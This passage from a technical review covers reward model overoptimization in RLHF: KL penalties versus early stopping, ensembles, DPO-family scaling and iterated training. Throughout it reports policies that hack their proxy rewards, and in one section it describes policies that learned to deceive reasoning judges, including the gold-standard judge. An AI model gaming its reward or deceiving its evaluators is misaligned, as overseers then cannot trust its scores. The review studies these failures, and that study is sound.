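The runs with a KL penalty used a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, with several values of the penalty weight τ. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, but gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as equivalent to early stopping.

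At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy reward than unpenalized policies, but not higher gold reward. A developer watching only the proxy reward would conclude that the penalty made training more efficient.

If the equivalence is general, a developer can pick a KL budget from the curve, then either stop the run there or set τ so that the run settles there. The researchers cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In an online discussion, Leo Gao, writing as leogao, said that the equivalence was based on seeing the curves overlap. The overlap had recurred in other environments but not in some other settings, and he was less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper.

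A reader in that discussion reasonably objected that the equivalence should not hold for a very large proxy trained on plenty of data. Such a proxy should approximate the gold model, so the penalty, which raises proxy reward at a given KL divergence, should raise gold reward too. Gao guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, that the policy exploits the proxy during the extra steps, and that this effect might disappear once reward models are good enough.

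Gao and colleagues, like Coste and colleagues, record gold reward and KL divergence throughout a single run. But a policy taken from the middle of a run may not be the best one available at that KL divergence, and longer training might find a better one. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty weight, roughly to convergence, and built their curve from the endpoints. The two procedures give the same curve only if the equivalence holds.

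More recently, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies without a KL penalty because it hadn't improved results. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping a run when a detector signaled reward hacking gave a higher win rate than adding a penalty. Neither result contradicts the equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping, since a penalty that holds the policy short of its peak will do worse than a well-timed stop.

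Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did find a benefit. They used early stopping in every run, with and without a penalty, and a language model judged the answers against reference answers:

| Policy size | Win rate without penalty | Win rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
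| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If a penalty's only effect were to stop a run early, these columns should match. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers searched for the best penalty weight and chose the stopping point by win rate on training prompts, which may have missed the peak. But these limitations alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 4 to 9 points at every size.

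In their other experiment, the penalty measures distance from a recent copy of the policy, and the current policy periodically replaces that copy. Plotted against KL divergence from the original reference policy, gold reward was higher with these resets than with any fixed-reference penalty weight they tried. The reward model was the same throughout, so the position of the curve depends on the training procedure as well as the reward model.

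PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which also slows its drift from the reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. A developer who changes the update size or the clipping range may therefore need to refit the curve.

### Reading α and β as two kinds of Goodhart effect

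Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this happens into four types. Gao and colleagues use two of them to interpret their coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, as in the best-of-n example where only half of every gain in proxy reward was a gain in gold reward. More generally, if gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, answers with proxy reward r have an average gold reward of

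r × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues use the difference between its slope and α to measure this effect.

The researchers attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. If they are right about the cause, the decline in β as proxy reward models get larger means that larger proxies are more robust.

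This interpretation fits best-of-n better than PPO. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, but in the PPO formula it is the gold reward at 1 nat. Measuring KL divergence in bits wouldn't move the PPO curve or its peak, but the new α would be a mixture of the old α and β, so PPO's α can't cleanly isolate one cause.

The argument that noise can't produce the bend also assumes that the noise is normal or tightly bounded. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the possibility that other kinds of noise contribute. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy can then get a very high proxy reward by making those overestimated answers slightly more likely, which adds little KL divergence and doesn't improve quality. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, and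 a KL budget wouldn't either.

Gao and colleagues warn mainly about adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, but expected it could break the trends they had found, so they advised care in extrapolating them. Liu and colleagues have since observed something close to this. Their policies, trained against judges that reason before giving a score, learned to write answers that deceived the judges, including the much larger one that served as the gold standard. Gold reward stayed high in those runs even though the answers were bad, so a curve fitted to it would have given no reason to stop.

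### Open models, noisy labels and ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, all from the Pythia family. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences. Overoptimization also appeared under PPO in this setup, and larger reward models and more data again gave higher gold reward. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall in gold reward with a third model family, OPT, using a policy and a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters each and a gold model of 6.7 billion.

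Coste and colleagues didn't publish values of α and β, but they changed two parts of the training setup and showed how each affected the curve. One was label noise. Like Dubois and colleagues, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With clean labels, they found it hard to observe any overoptimization under best-of-n, even at n = 12,500, but with noisy labels they saw it within the same range. A KL budget based on a fit to clean labels would therefore have been too high for a reward model trained on noisy ones, even with the same number of comparisons.

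The other change was to replace the single reward model with an ensemble of five, trained on the same data from different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores in several ways:

- The mean, which a single badly mistaken member can still inflate.
- The lowest score, so that the policy gains only when all five members approve.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes answers on which the members disagree.

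Under best-of-n at n = 12,500, all of these beat the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean still overoptimized, and only with noisy labels.

Under PPO, optimizing the lowest score across reward models or the variance-penalized mean reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with τ = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required τ = 0.2 and produced a considerably worse policy. The appropriate penalty weight therefore changed by a factor of 20 depending on how the reward scores were combined, even though the policy, the data and the size of each reward model stayed the same.

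The researchers extended some runs from 3,000 PPO steps to 10,000. With the ensembles and the small penalty, gold reward stayed near its best level, and they concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. In the formula, this corresponds to a β so small that no practical run would reach the predicted peak. By contrast, a policy trained on a single reward model answered a question about the nearest airport to Seattle by repeatedly stating that the airport is a major hub.

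The KL values on the horizontal axis also can't be compared directly between the two studies. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated KL divergence as the average of ½(ln(p/p₀))², where p and p₀ are the probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. This estimate is never negative and varies less than the plain average of ln(p/p₀), but it is accurate only while the two policies are similar. For the policy that gives answer A 90% of the time instead of 50%, the estimate is 0.28 nats and the true value is 0.37. If ln(p/p₀) were 10 for every answer, the estimate would be 50 nats and the true value 10. A KL budget taken from one of their plots therefore applies only to KL measured with the same estimator.

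Eisenstein and colleagues, using human preference data, were less hopeful about ensembles. Ensembles were more robust than single reward models, particularly when the members were pretrained separately, unlike those in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. But reward hacking persisted wherever all the members made the same mistake. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants gave formulaic answers. In such cases the members' scores agree, so neither the lowest score nor a penalty on disagreement shows that the policy has passed its peak.

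## DPO, IPO and SLiC: the PPO curve fitted to win rates

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, its win rate on a dialogue task fell slightly late in training, and they asked whether this was overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all overoptimize, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO describes the results fairly well, though the paper didn't use the formula to predict a run.

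### From a preference loss to a policy update

For each preference pair, all three methods calculate a margin,

m = τ × [ln(p/p₀) for the preferred answer − ln(p/p₀) for the rejected answer]

where p and p₀ are again the probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. The margin is zero at the start and grows as the odds shift toward the preferred answer. The methods differ in the loss they compute from it:

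| Method | Loss for one pair | What happens as m grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + exp(−m)) | The push weakens but never stops |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | The push stops at m = 1 and reverses beyond it |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The push is constant up to m = 1, then stops |

A DPO update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(m)). That factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4, so the pairs the policy still ranks wrongly count most. Training doesn't sample any answers from the policy.

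The penalty weight τ determines how far the policy must move to reach a given margin. For m = 1, the log-odds must change by 1/τ, so the odds change about sevenfold at τ = 0.5 and 22,000-fold at τ = 0.1. A low τ therefore amounts to a large KL budget, although the developer never sets that budget in nats.

In PPO, the proxy reward is a fixed function. The nearest equivalent in DPO is the implicit reward τ ln(p/p₀), which changes whenever the policy does. Its average over the policy's own answers is τ times the KL divergence, so for a given τ, plotting it against KL divergence would give a straight line regardless of answer quality. That leaves the relationship between answer quality and KL divergence to study.

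### Sixty-three runs on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, with 92,000 preference pairs, and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on summaries, then trained it for one pass through the pairs with each of the three losses at seven values of τ. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset, and they used the models' win rate in place of gold reward.

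These win rates are fairly noisy. Each is measured on 256 prompts, giving a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%, and the researchers could run only one random seed per setting. The height of a win-rate curve also depends a good deal on the judge, and GPT-4 is an imperfect stand-in for people. In a test from the original DPO paper, people preferred the fine-tuned reference model's summaries to a PPO policy's 43% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 32% of the time, even with the better of two prompts.

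Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased under all three losses. Lower values of τ led to higher KL divergence by the end of the epoch. In the runs with the loosest constraints, the win rate peaked after about 25% of the epoch, then declined while KL divergence kept growing. That peak came after only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so the true peak could have come noticeably earlier or later.

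A later experiment found a peak at a similar point in training with a different model and judge. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the same summarization task, with a gold reward model as the judge and three seeds per setting. At τ = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants meant to fix its overoptimization peaked after 30–40% of the data. One epoch, a common default for DPO, seems to be well past the best stopping point when constraints are loose.

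At the same τ, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models did, and its win rates were lower and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rates declined less. These results don't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two policy sizes, because they held the reward model fixed while they changed the policy. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the peak.

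IPO ended at lower KL divergences than DPO and SLiC for the same τ, and its win rate declined less, hardly at all with the largest model. A plausible reason is that the IPO loss penalizes a pair's margin for exceeding 1, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin. This doesn't show that IPO is the better method, because a given τ constrains each loss differently. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* also warns that comparisons of such methods usually mix the algorithm's effect with that of the training recipe. Rafailov and colleagues used one recipe for all the losses but didn't tune it for each.

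The researchers also tested whether length alone explained the decline, since DPO tends to produce longer and longer answers. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smaller models, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features of the data.

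To check the result on a second model and dataset, they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, using DPO and SLiC. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. So this pattern isn't specific to Pythia or Reddit posts, though neither test used a model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### How much the fit establishes

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with the GPT-4 win rate as R. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. They found this somewhat surprising, because nothing in the formula's origin suggests that it should apply to win rates or to a method without a reward model.

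The quadratic in KL divergence is a weak baseline, however. Early gains should be proportional to d, so the true curve should rise steeply and then flatten when plotted against KL divergence. A parabola on that axis is symmetric, so it has to fall as steeply as it rose. When the researchers tried a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, its error was about the same as the PPO formula's. The evidence favors d over KL divergence as the axis, but it doesn't favor the PPO formula over the quadratic in d.

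That matters a lot for forecasting, but little for describing a curve whose peak is already in the data. In the earlier PPO example, with α = 1 and β = 1/3, gold reward peaks at 55 nats. If a developer had measured it only at 1 and 4 nats, both the PPO and best-of-n formulas would fit those two points exactly, but the PPO formula would put the peak at 55 nats and the best-of-n formula would put it at 7. Without a reason to prefer one formula, a developer early in a DPO run could justify either KL budget.

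The formula also has a problem at the other end of the curve, where it gives R = 0 at d = 0. That suited Gao and colleagues, whose gold scores started at zero. But a reference policy already writes decent summaries, so it wins some comparisons against human-written ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula without a constant term and don't mention subtracting the starting win rate. Taken literally, their curve starts at a win rate of 0%. Because the formula is infinitely steep at the origin, the curve can climb quickly to realistic values, which makes the misfit easy to overlook on a plot.

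An invented example shows how much the starting value can matter. Suppose the reference policy wins 30% of comparisons, optimization adds a gain that follows the PPO formula exactly, and the win rate peaks at 55% at 25 nats.

| Where the developer measures | Forecast peak without a starting value | True peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 nats | 49% at 3.4 nats | 55% at 25 nats |
| 4 and 100 nats | 66% at 28 nats | 55% at 25 nats |

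With measurements on both sides of the peak, the fit gets the peak's location nearly right but its height wrong. With only early measurements, the initial 30% win rate looks like a rapid gain that has since run out, so the fitted curve puts the stopping point far too early. An easy fix is to measure the reference policy's win rate before training and subtract it from each measurement.

The researchers also fitted one curve to the results from all seven values of τ, and in a second set of plots added the intermediate checkpoints. This assumes that only d matters, so a policy stopped early at a low τ is as good as one that finished the epoch at a higher τ and the same d. Gao and colleagues observed something like this for PPO with and without a KL penalty, but here it is assumed for direct alignment algorithms.

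Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curve to all the points they had and made no out-of-sample prediction. They could have fitted it to six values of τ and predicted the seventh, or used the two smaller models to forecast the largest. They also don't report α and β, so no one else can extrapolate a trend in the coefficients.

### Why a PPO fit can't be carried over to DPO

The fit doesn't support using an old PPO curve to set the KL budget for a new DPO run, even though the curves share a shape. The study included no PPO runs, and its coefficients are in units of win rate, which can't exceed 100%, while Gao and colleagues' are in standard deviations of gold reward. Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL divergence to compare how much two different algorithms have optimized, a problem that affects the choice of axis in general.

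Direct comparisons between methods suggest that their curves differ. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and scored the results with the same sentiment classifier that had labeled the preference pairs. DPO achieved higher true reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could optimize the true reward directly. Although the two methods have the same objective in theory, a PPO curve would have underestimated the reward DPO could reach at a given KL budget.

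Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated one likely cause. They used the IPO loss throughout and changed only where the answers came from:

- In the offline version, the policy trained on a fixed set of pairs, as in ordinary DPO or IPO.
- In the online version, the current policy wrote new pairs throughout training, and a proxy preference model, trained on that same fixed set, picked the winners.

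The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels and judged the results. In both versions, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased on all four datasets. But online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and had a higher peak on every dataset, with the largest differences in summarization and helpfulness. It did so even though the offline version had an advantage, since the researchers pooled its results from many hyperparameter settings and hardly tuned the online version.

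Broader data coverage can't explain the whole gap. When Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them, performance barely improved on most datasets. Training on pairs written by the finished online policy helped even less, although those answers were much better. It seemed to matter that the pairs came from the policy as it was at that point in training. If the same loss and the same original labels yield different curves depending on where the answers come from, a curve from PPO, which also trains on the policy's own answers, is a doubtful guide to an offline DPO run. It may be a better guide to online DPO, including the kind with generative judges that *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* examines.

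### How quality falls without a reward model to exploit

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in DPO's win rate to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. The explanation differs from PPO's because DPO doesn't search during training for answers that a reward model overrates.

The loss depends only on the relative odds of the two answers in each pair. Suppose that the reference policy gives the preferred and the rejected answer 10% each, leaving 80% for everything else. Here are two ways to make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one:

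| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Policy 1 | 18.2% | 1.8% | 80% |
| Policy 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |

Both policies have the same margin and therefore the same loss. But Policy 2 has moved most of the probability of both answers to others that no preference pair covers, and those may be excellent or gibberish. Real datasets contain a tiny share of all possible answers, which leaves many others that could receive this probability. The researchers prove that, under conditions that conflicting preferences can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimize the loss and still assign probability to answers outside the data.

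To test whether training reaches such policies, they built a toy language with three choices at each of three steps. They trained a small recurrent network on three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, and the probability of the preferred sequence often fell. Repeated DPO runs spread the probability differently, as expected if the loss doesn't determine where it goes. They chose the extreme case of one preference pair to exaggerate the effect, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is in a real run.

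A falling probability for preferred answers isn't a warning sign by itself, because the reference policy has usually trained on those answers and almost any change makes them less likely on average. Win rates plotted against the size of this drop showed the same hump as before, first rising and then falling as the drop grew.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a complementary explanation for why loose constraints are worse. Near the reference policy, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that rewards larger margins and a term that penalizes their squares. If the pairs come from the current policy, the squared term pushes in the same direction as a KL penalty would. Offline, the pairs come from a fixed source, and the squared term acts like a KL penalty only while the policy stays close to that source, so on this account the built-in penalty fails when the policy has moved far enough to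 need it. In a toy problem with four possible answers, the two directions agreed well at high τ, diverged as τ fell, and could even become opposed.

Their remedy gives more weight to pairs the current policy is still likely to write, and caps the weights. At τ = 0.01 the policy settled at a d of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and its win rate didn't decline over two epochs. They compare this to early stopping without an evaluation set. The result supports their explanation, and it also means a modest change to the loss can remove the peak that a developer had planned to forecast.

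*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested whether trained models still produced validly formatted output on unfamiliar inputs. DPO failed at low τ. GRPO did not, because it samples from the policy during training and immediately penalizes every badly formatted answer.

### Accuracy and training loss as warning signs

Neither training loss nor ranking accuracy is a reliable guide to when to stop a DPO run. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate.

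Tang and colleagues found a similar result. Their offline policies learned to rank 60–70% of the pairs in the original dataset correctly. The online policies stayed at or below 50%, no better than guessing, yet wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy and win rate were nearly unrelated.

The two policies in the table of odds show how this can happen, since they have the same loss and rank the pair equally well but may write very different answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues more generally that improving the objective of DPO and its relatives doesn't correspond to improving the win rate. A developer therefore can't pick the best DPO checkpoint from the training log, and has to sample answers from several checkpoints and have a person or a model judge them.

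## Repeated rounds of RLHF: a predicted gain and a measured plateau

Developers often train the policy for a while, collect new preferences on its latest answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. If every round worked like the first, one fitted curve would give the KL budget for all of them. Gao and colleagues derived a forecast from this assumption in 2022 but did not test the forecast, and later measurements suggest that it is too optimistic.

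### What happens in a round

Researchers call this procedure iterated or online RLHF. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) divides each round into three steps:

1. A reward model trains on preference pairs.
2. The policy trains against that reward model, often with a KL penalty.
3. The updated policy writes new pairs of answers, which supply the preferences for the next round.

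*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, attributes reward models' weakness on high-scoring answers to training data from the initial policy, whose answers mostly deserve low scores. Labeling the optimized policy's better answers supplies the missing data. The survey describes this procedure as effective but expensive, since people have to label new answers in each round.

The new labels cover only responses the current policy is likely to write. If the policy gives the best answer to a prompt a tiny probability, ordinary sampling may never produce that answer, however many rounds are run.

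### The forecast for k rounds

Gao and colleagues start from their PPO curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), and split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each. They make two assumptions:

- The coefficients α and β are the same in every round.
- Distances add up, so k rounds of d/k take the policy a distance d from where it began.

Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and k of them together give

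R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The assumption about distances comes from single PPO runs. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The assumption of constant coefficients is stronger than it may seem, because it requires a policy that has already improved to gain as much from its next stretch of training as the initial policy gained from its first.

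Over the same distance, k rounds gain β d ln k more than a single round. Gao and colleagues point out that k appears only in the β term, so extra rounds don't recover anything lost through α, such as from noise in the reward model.

With α = 1 and β = 1/3, the predicted gold reward is 2.5 for one round to 55 nats, 4.2 for two rounds over the same distance, and 5.9 for four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds another 1.7, without limit, so a thousand tiny rounds within the same 55 nats would bring 19.5, which can't be right. Adding rounds makes the forecast depend more on the PPO curve near d = 0, where it is unreliable. Gao and colleagues accordingly warn that the result stops applying above some number of rounds, and they leave finding that number to further research.

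A developer who wants the highest possible gold reward would instead run every round to its own peak. The k-round curve has zero slope at k × d*, where d* is the one-round peak, and its height there is k times the one-round height. Since KL divergence is the square of d, it grows by a factor of k²:

| Rounds | KL at the peak (nats) | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 218 | 4.9 |
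| 4 | 874 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 5,460 | 24.6 |

The k-round curve is the one-round curve scaled by a factor of k on both axes. Any other one-round formula would scale the same way, including the quadratic for best-of-n, so an experiment with several rounds tests the two assumptions and not the logarithm. The bottom row already looks doubtful, because gold reward is in standard deviations and it is hard to believe that answers averaging 25 standard deviations above the initial policy's exist.

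### Four rounds with a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the first systematic study of overoptimization over several rounds. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most proxy reward models had 70 million. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm reward model that Coste and colleagues had used.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on these preferences, starting from the same checkpoint each round, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a small KL penalty (τ = 0.0001). Every 300 steps, they scored answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran eight random seeds for every design except one, which had four.

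The designs differed in what they carried over from earlier rounds. A proxy could train on only the newest preferences, on all the preferences so far, or on a fixed-size sample of them. The policy could restart from the initial policy, as in Bai and colleagues' work, continue from the last round's result, or start from weights partway between the previous round's starting and finishing weights.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. The later rounds depended on the design:

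| Start of each round | Preference data | Gold reward in rounds 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | All rounds pooled | Best overall; still positive at high KL in round 4 |
| Initial policy | Constant-size sample | Improved each round; below pooling, mainly at 50–200 nats |
| Initial policy | Newest only | Close to the constant-size sample, slightly lower |
| Last round's policy | Constant-size sample | Fell again in round 2; average never above zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

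For most designs, the gains shrank after three rounds. Under the k-round forecast, the fourth round should add as much as the first.

Wolf and colleagues compared plotted curves without fitting α and β, so their results don't show how much each coefficient changed. Reading a KL budget off the plots also requires care, because the researchers grouped measurements from all seeds by KL divergence and averaged within each group. Seeds that reached only lower KL values don't contribute to the high-KL averages, so the average curve may turn down at a point where no individual run did.

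### Restarting breaks the sum of distances

When each round restarts from the initial policy, distances don't add across rounds. The policy in round four starts at d = 0 and ends only as far from the initial policy as a single run takes it. The earlier rounds contribute only a better reward model.

The coefficients aren't constant either. Gold reward in round four stayed positive at KL values where it had collapsed in round one, whereas constant coefficients would have produced the same curve in both rounds. This is unsurprising with pooled data, because the round-four proxy trains on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and more data also reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' single-round experiments. But the design that used only the newest preferences also improved substantially on round one, even though its proxies had 1,000 comparisons in every round. That improvement presumably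 came from labeling answers generated by an optimized policy, although this was the design with only four seeds.

The plateau also makes sense if the policy restarts. A better reward model can raise gold reward only to the level the policy would reach by training on the gold model itself for the same number of steps. As the proxy approaches the gold model, less room for improvement remains. Wolf and colleagues saw the gap between proxy and gold reward narrow from round to round, and the gains shrank with it.

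After four rounds, every design still showed some overoptimization, with a gap remaining between proxy and gold scores. The researchers also put both sets of scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions, because two reward models can agree on average and still disagree about the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions came closer together until the policy's answers resembled those in the proxy's training data, then moved apart again at higher KL. They moved apart fastest in round one.

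It is unclear how much of this applies to larger projects. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than 2,000 comparisons, and the first round here had only 1,000. Its proxy was therefore probably unusually weak, which left later rounds a lot of room to improve. A developer who starts with 100,000 comparisons should expect less improvement from a second round.

### Continuing carries the damage forward

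Continuing from the last policy is closer to what the k-round formula describes. Distances accumulate in this design, so Wolf and colleagues' later rounds started at high KL divergence. For small changes, however, KL divergence behaves like a squared length, so d adds up exactly only if every round pushes the policy in the same direction. In that case, four rounds of 55 nats would end 874 nats from the initial policy. If the rounds pushed in unrelated directions, they would end at about 218 nats. A new reward model that corrects the old one's mistakes should push the policy partly backward, which would make the total even smaller.

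Constant coefficients fare worse. The continued policies gained nothing on average in rounds three and four, although restarted policies that sampled preferences the same way improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform after so much optimization. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy still sometimes produces.

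The k-fold gain requires every round to stop at its peak, but these rounds ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, well into overoptimization, so they aren't a fair test of the forecast at its best. Under the formula, a round that runs to 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak loses its whole gain, and k such rounds add up to zero. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for any design that doesn't restart, but their study doesn't include the obvious experiment of stopping every round at its measured peak and continuing from there.

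The compromise, averaging weights, improved steadily but still trailed restarting after four rounds, and it couldn't recover the seeds that had overoptimized most. It performed much better with proxies of 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues suspect that weight averaging could match or overtake restarting given more rounds, since a policy that restarts from the same point each round can't build on earlier optimization.

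Larger proxies also helped two methods that reuse old reward models instead of old data. One averages the scores of all the proxies trained so far, and the other takes the lowest score. When the proxies had 70 million parameters, averaging did no better than using the newest proxy alone. With 160 million parameters, both methods came close to the results of pooling the data by round four.

Retraining can make a reward model worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces them. In their small-scale experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They trace the problem to PPO treating the reward model as fixed. An objective that took retraining into account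 would penalize answers that the current model overrates, because new labels would lower their scores in the next round. Adding an approximation of this penalty produced better answers than standard iterated RLHF with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For forecasting, this means that β could rise as well as fall from one round to the next.

The coefficients also aren't guaranteed to settle. Wolf and colleagues consider a known theorem on models that influence their own future training data. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a reward model that further optimization and retraining leave unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly, and PPO generally doesn't satisfy it.

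### Reusing a KL budget in the next round

A KL budget must specify which policy it measures distance from. Gauthier and colleagues note that iterated methods can measure KL from either the fixed base model or the previous round's policy. Iterated DPO usually uses the previous round's policy as the new reference. The drawback, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), is that if noisy preferences have distorted that policy, the distortion passes into the next round's objective and can then grow.

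Suppose that a developer finds a peak at 55 nats in the first round and keeps that budget.

If distance is always measured from the initial policy and each round continues from the last one, the first round uses up the whole budget. Dividing the budget equally among four rounds in advance would give each round a quarter of the distance, or only 3.4 nats measured from its own start. If distance is measured from the previous policy instead, every round gets its own 55 nats. This is safe only if the coefficients still apply in later rounds, and the evidence for that is poor. A smaller budget makes sense here because an overoptimized policy is hard to repair, while an underoptimized one can still improve in the next round.

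If each round restarts with pooled data, 55 nats is probably too low for the later rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, pooling most clearly outperformed the other ways of handling data at KL distances between 50 and 200 nats, so a developer who stopped at 55 would have paid for the extra labels but missed most of the benefit. The k-round formula would raise the round-four budget to 874 nats, but it doesn't apply to this design because the distances don't accumulate across rounds.

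It seems more sensible to raise the KL budget in stages. The newest preference data covers answers from about the KL distance the previous round reached, and the proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy went past that distance. If round one stopped at 55 nats, there is little reason to trust the next reward model at 400 nats.

A developer with a gold model can also measure the curve again in each round. For Wolf and colleagues, four rounds of training took about 35 hours per seed on one GPU, and scoring the checkpoints with the gold model took another 18 hours. A forecast would be much more useful when people have to supply the scores. With pooled data, the most predictable change between rounds is the number of comparisons, so the forecast needs to relate the curve's peak to the size of the preference dataset.

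## Preference data: how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons

The α and β that Gao and colleagues fitted showed no clean trend as the preference data grew. Aouad and colleagues instead used theory to work out how large the KL budget K should be when the reward model has trained on M comparisons. In their analysis, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly like √min(ln M, K). The smaller of ln M and K therefore limits the gain, so K should grow with the logarithm of M.

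### Choosing from a list of answers

Their model replaces text generation with a choice from a long list of possible answers.

- Each answer has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- For any given prompt, each answer is admissible with probability p, independently of the others. The policy must choose an admissible answer.
- Before the prompt arrives, someone compares M pairs of answers, having picked the pairs without knowing the rewards or which answers will be admissible.
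- The reference policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The optimized policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

The gain is the optimized policy's average gold reward minus μ. The fraction p represents how well old comparisons carry over to new prompts. At p = 1, every compared answer is a candidate for every prompt, while at p = 0.01, one in a hundred is a candidate for any given prompt.

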